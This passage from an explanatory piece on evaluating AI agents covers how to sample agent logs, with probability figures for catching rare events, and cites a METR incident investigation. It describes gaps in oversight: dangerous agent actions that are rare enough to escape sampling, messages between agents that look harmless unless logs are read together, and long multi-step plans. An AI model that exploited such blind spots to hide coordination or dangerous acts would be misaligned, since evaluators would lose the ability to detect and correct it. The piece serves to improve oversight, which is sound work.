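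An AI system could point an evaluator to the strangest logs in minutes, and Dubois and colleagues suggest several targeted choices, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps. These selections will probably uncover known kinds of problem faster than spending 39 hours on logs that may contain nothing interesting. But they give her no basis for estimating how common a problem is, and they are less likely to turn up one that nobody thought to look for.

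### What the sample can miss

A random sample is a poor way to find rare events, however serious they are.

| Logs with the feature, out of 2,000 | Chance that 59 random logs include at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 3 | 9% |

If agents did something dangerous in three of the logs and the AI flagged none of them, the sample of 299 unflagged logs would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one. To find events this rare, the evaluator has to run broad AI searches, which raise many false alarms, and read the logs they flag.

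These figures are also correct only if she recognises the feature every time she sees it. If she notices it only half the time, her chance of spotting a feature present in 5% of the logs falls from 95% to 78%. If she found no cases in the 299 unflagged logs, there could then still be up to about 38 missed cases instead of 19. She could ask a second person to code some of the same logs independently, but they might both overlook a subtle problem.

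Some patterns are visible only when logs are read together. If one log contains a message and another contains the reply, each may look harmless alone. The chance that both are among 59 random logs is less than one in a thousand. METR's investigators dealt with this by tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them. An evaluator can start with a random log and follow its connections in the same way, but the logs she reaches are not a random sample.

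A reader also can't sample material that was left out of the collection. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before anyone reads the logs, which is reasonable for many questions but would hide a problem that made agents crash. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so logs it gave METR by searching for signs of the incident, and only later supplied a broader set. A random sample of the first set would have represented only the logs that matched OpenAI's search.

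The procedure also needs logs that a person can read in full. Reading 59 logs as long as those in METR's investigation would take thousands of hours. The evaluator would have to sample messages or short passages instead, and read a few steps before and after each one. She could still estimate how often something visible in a short passage occurs, but she would probably miss a plan that an agent carried out over thousands of steps.
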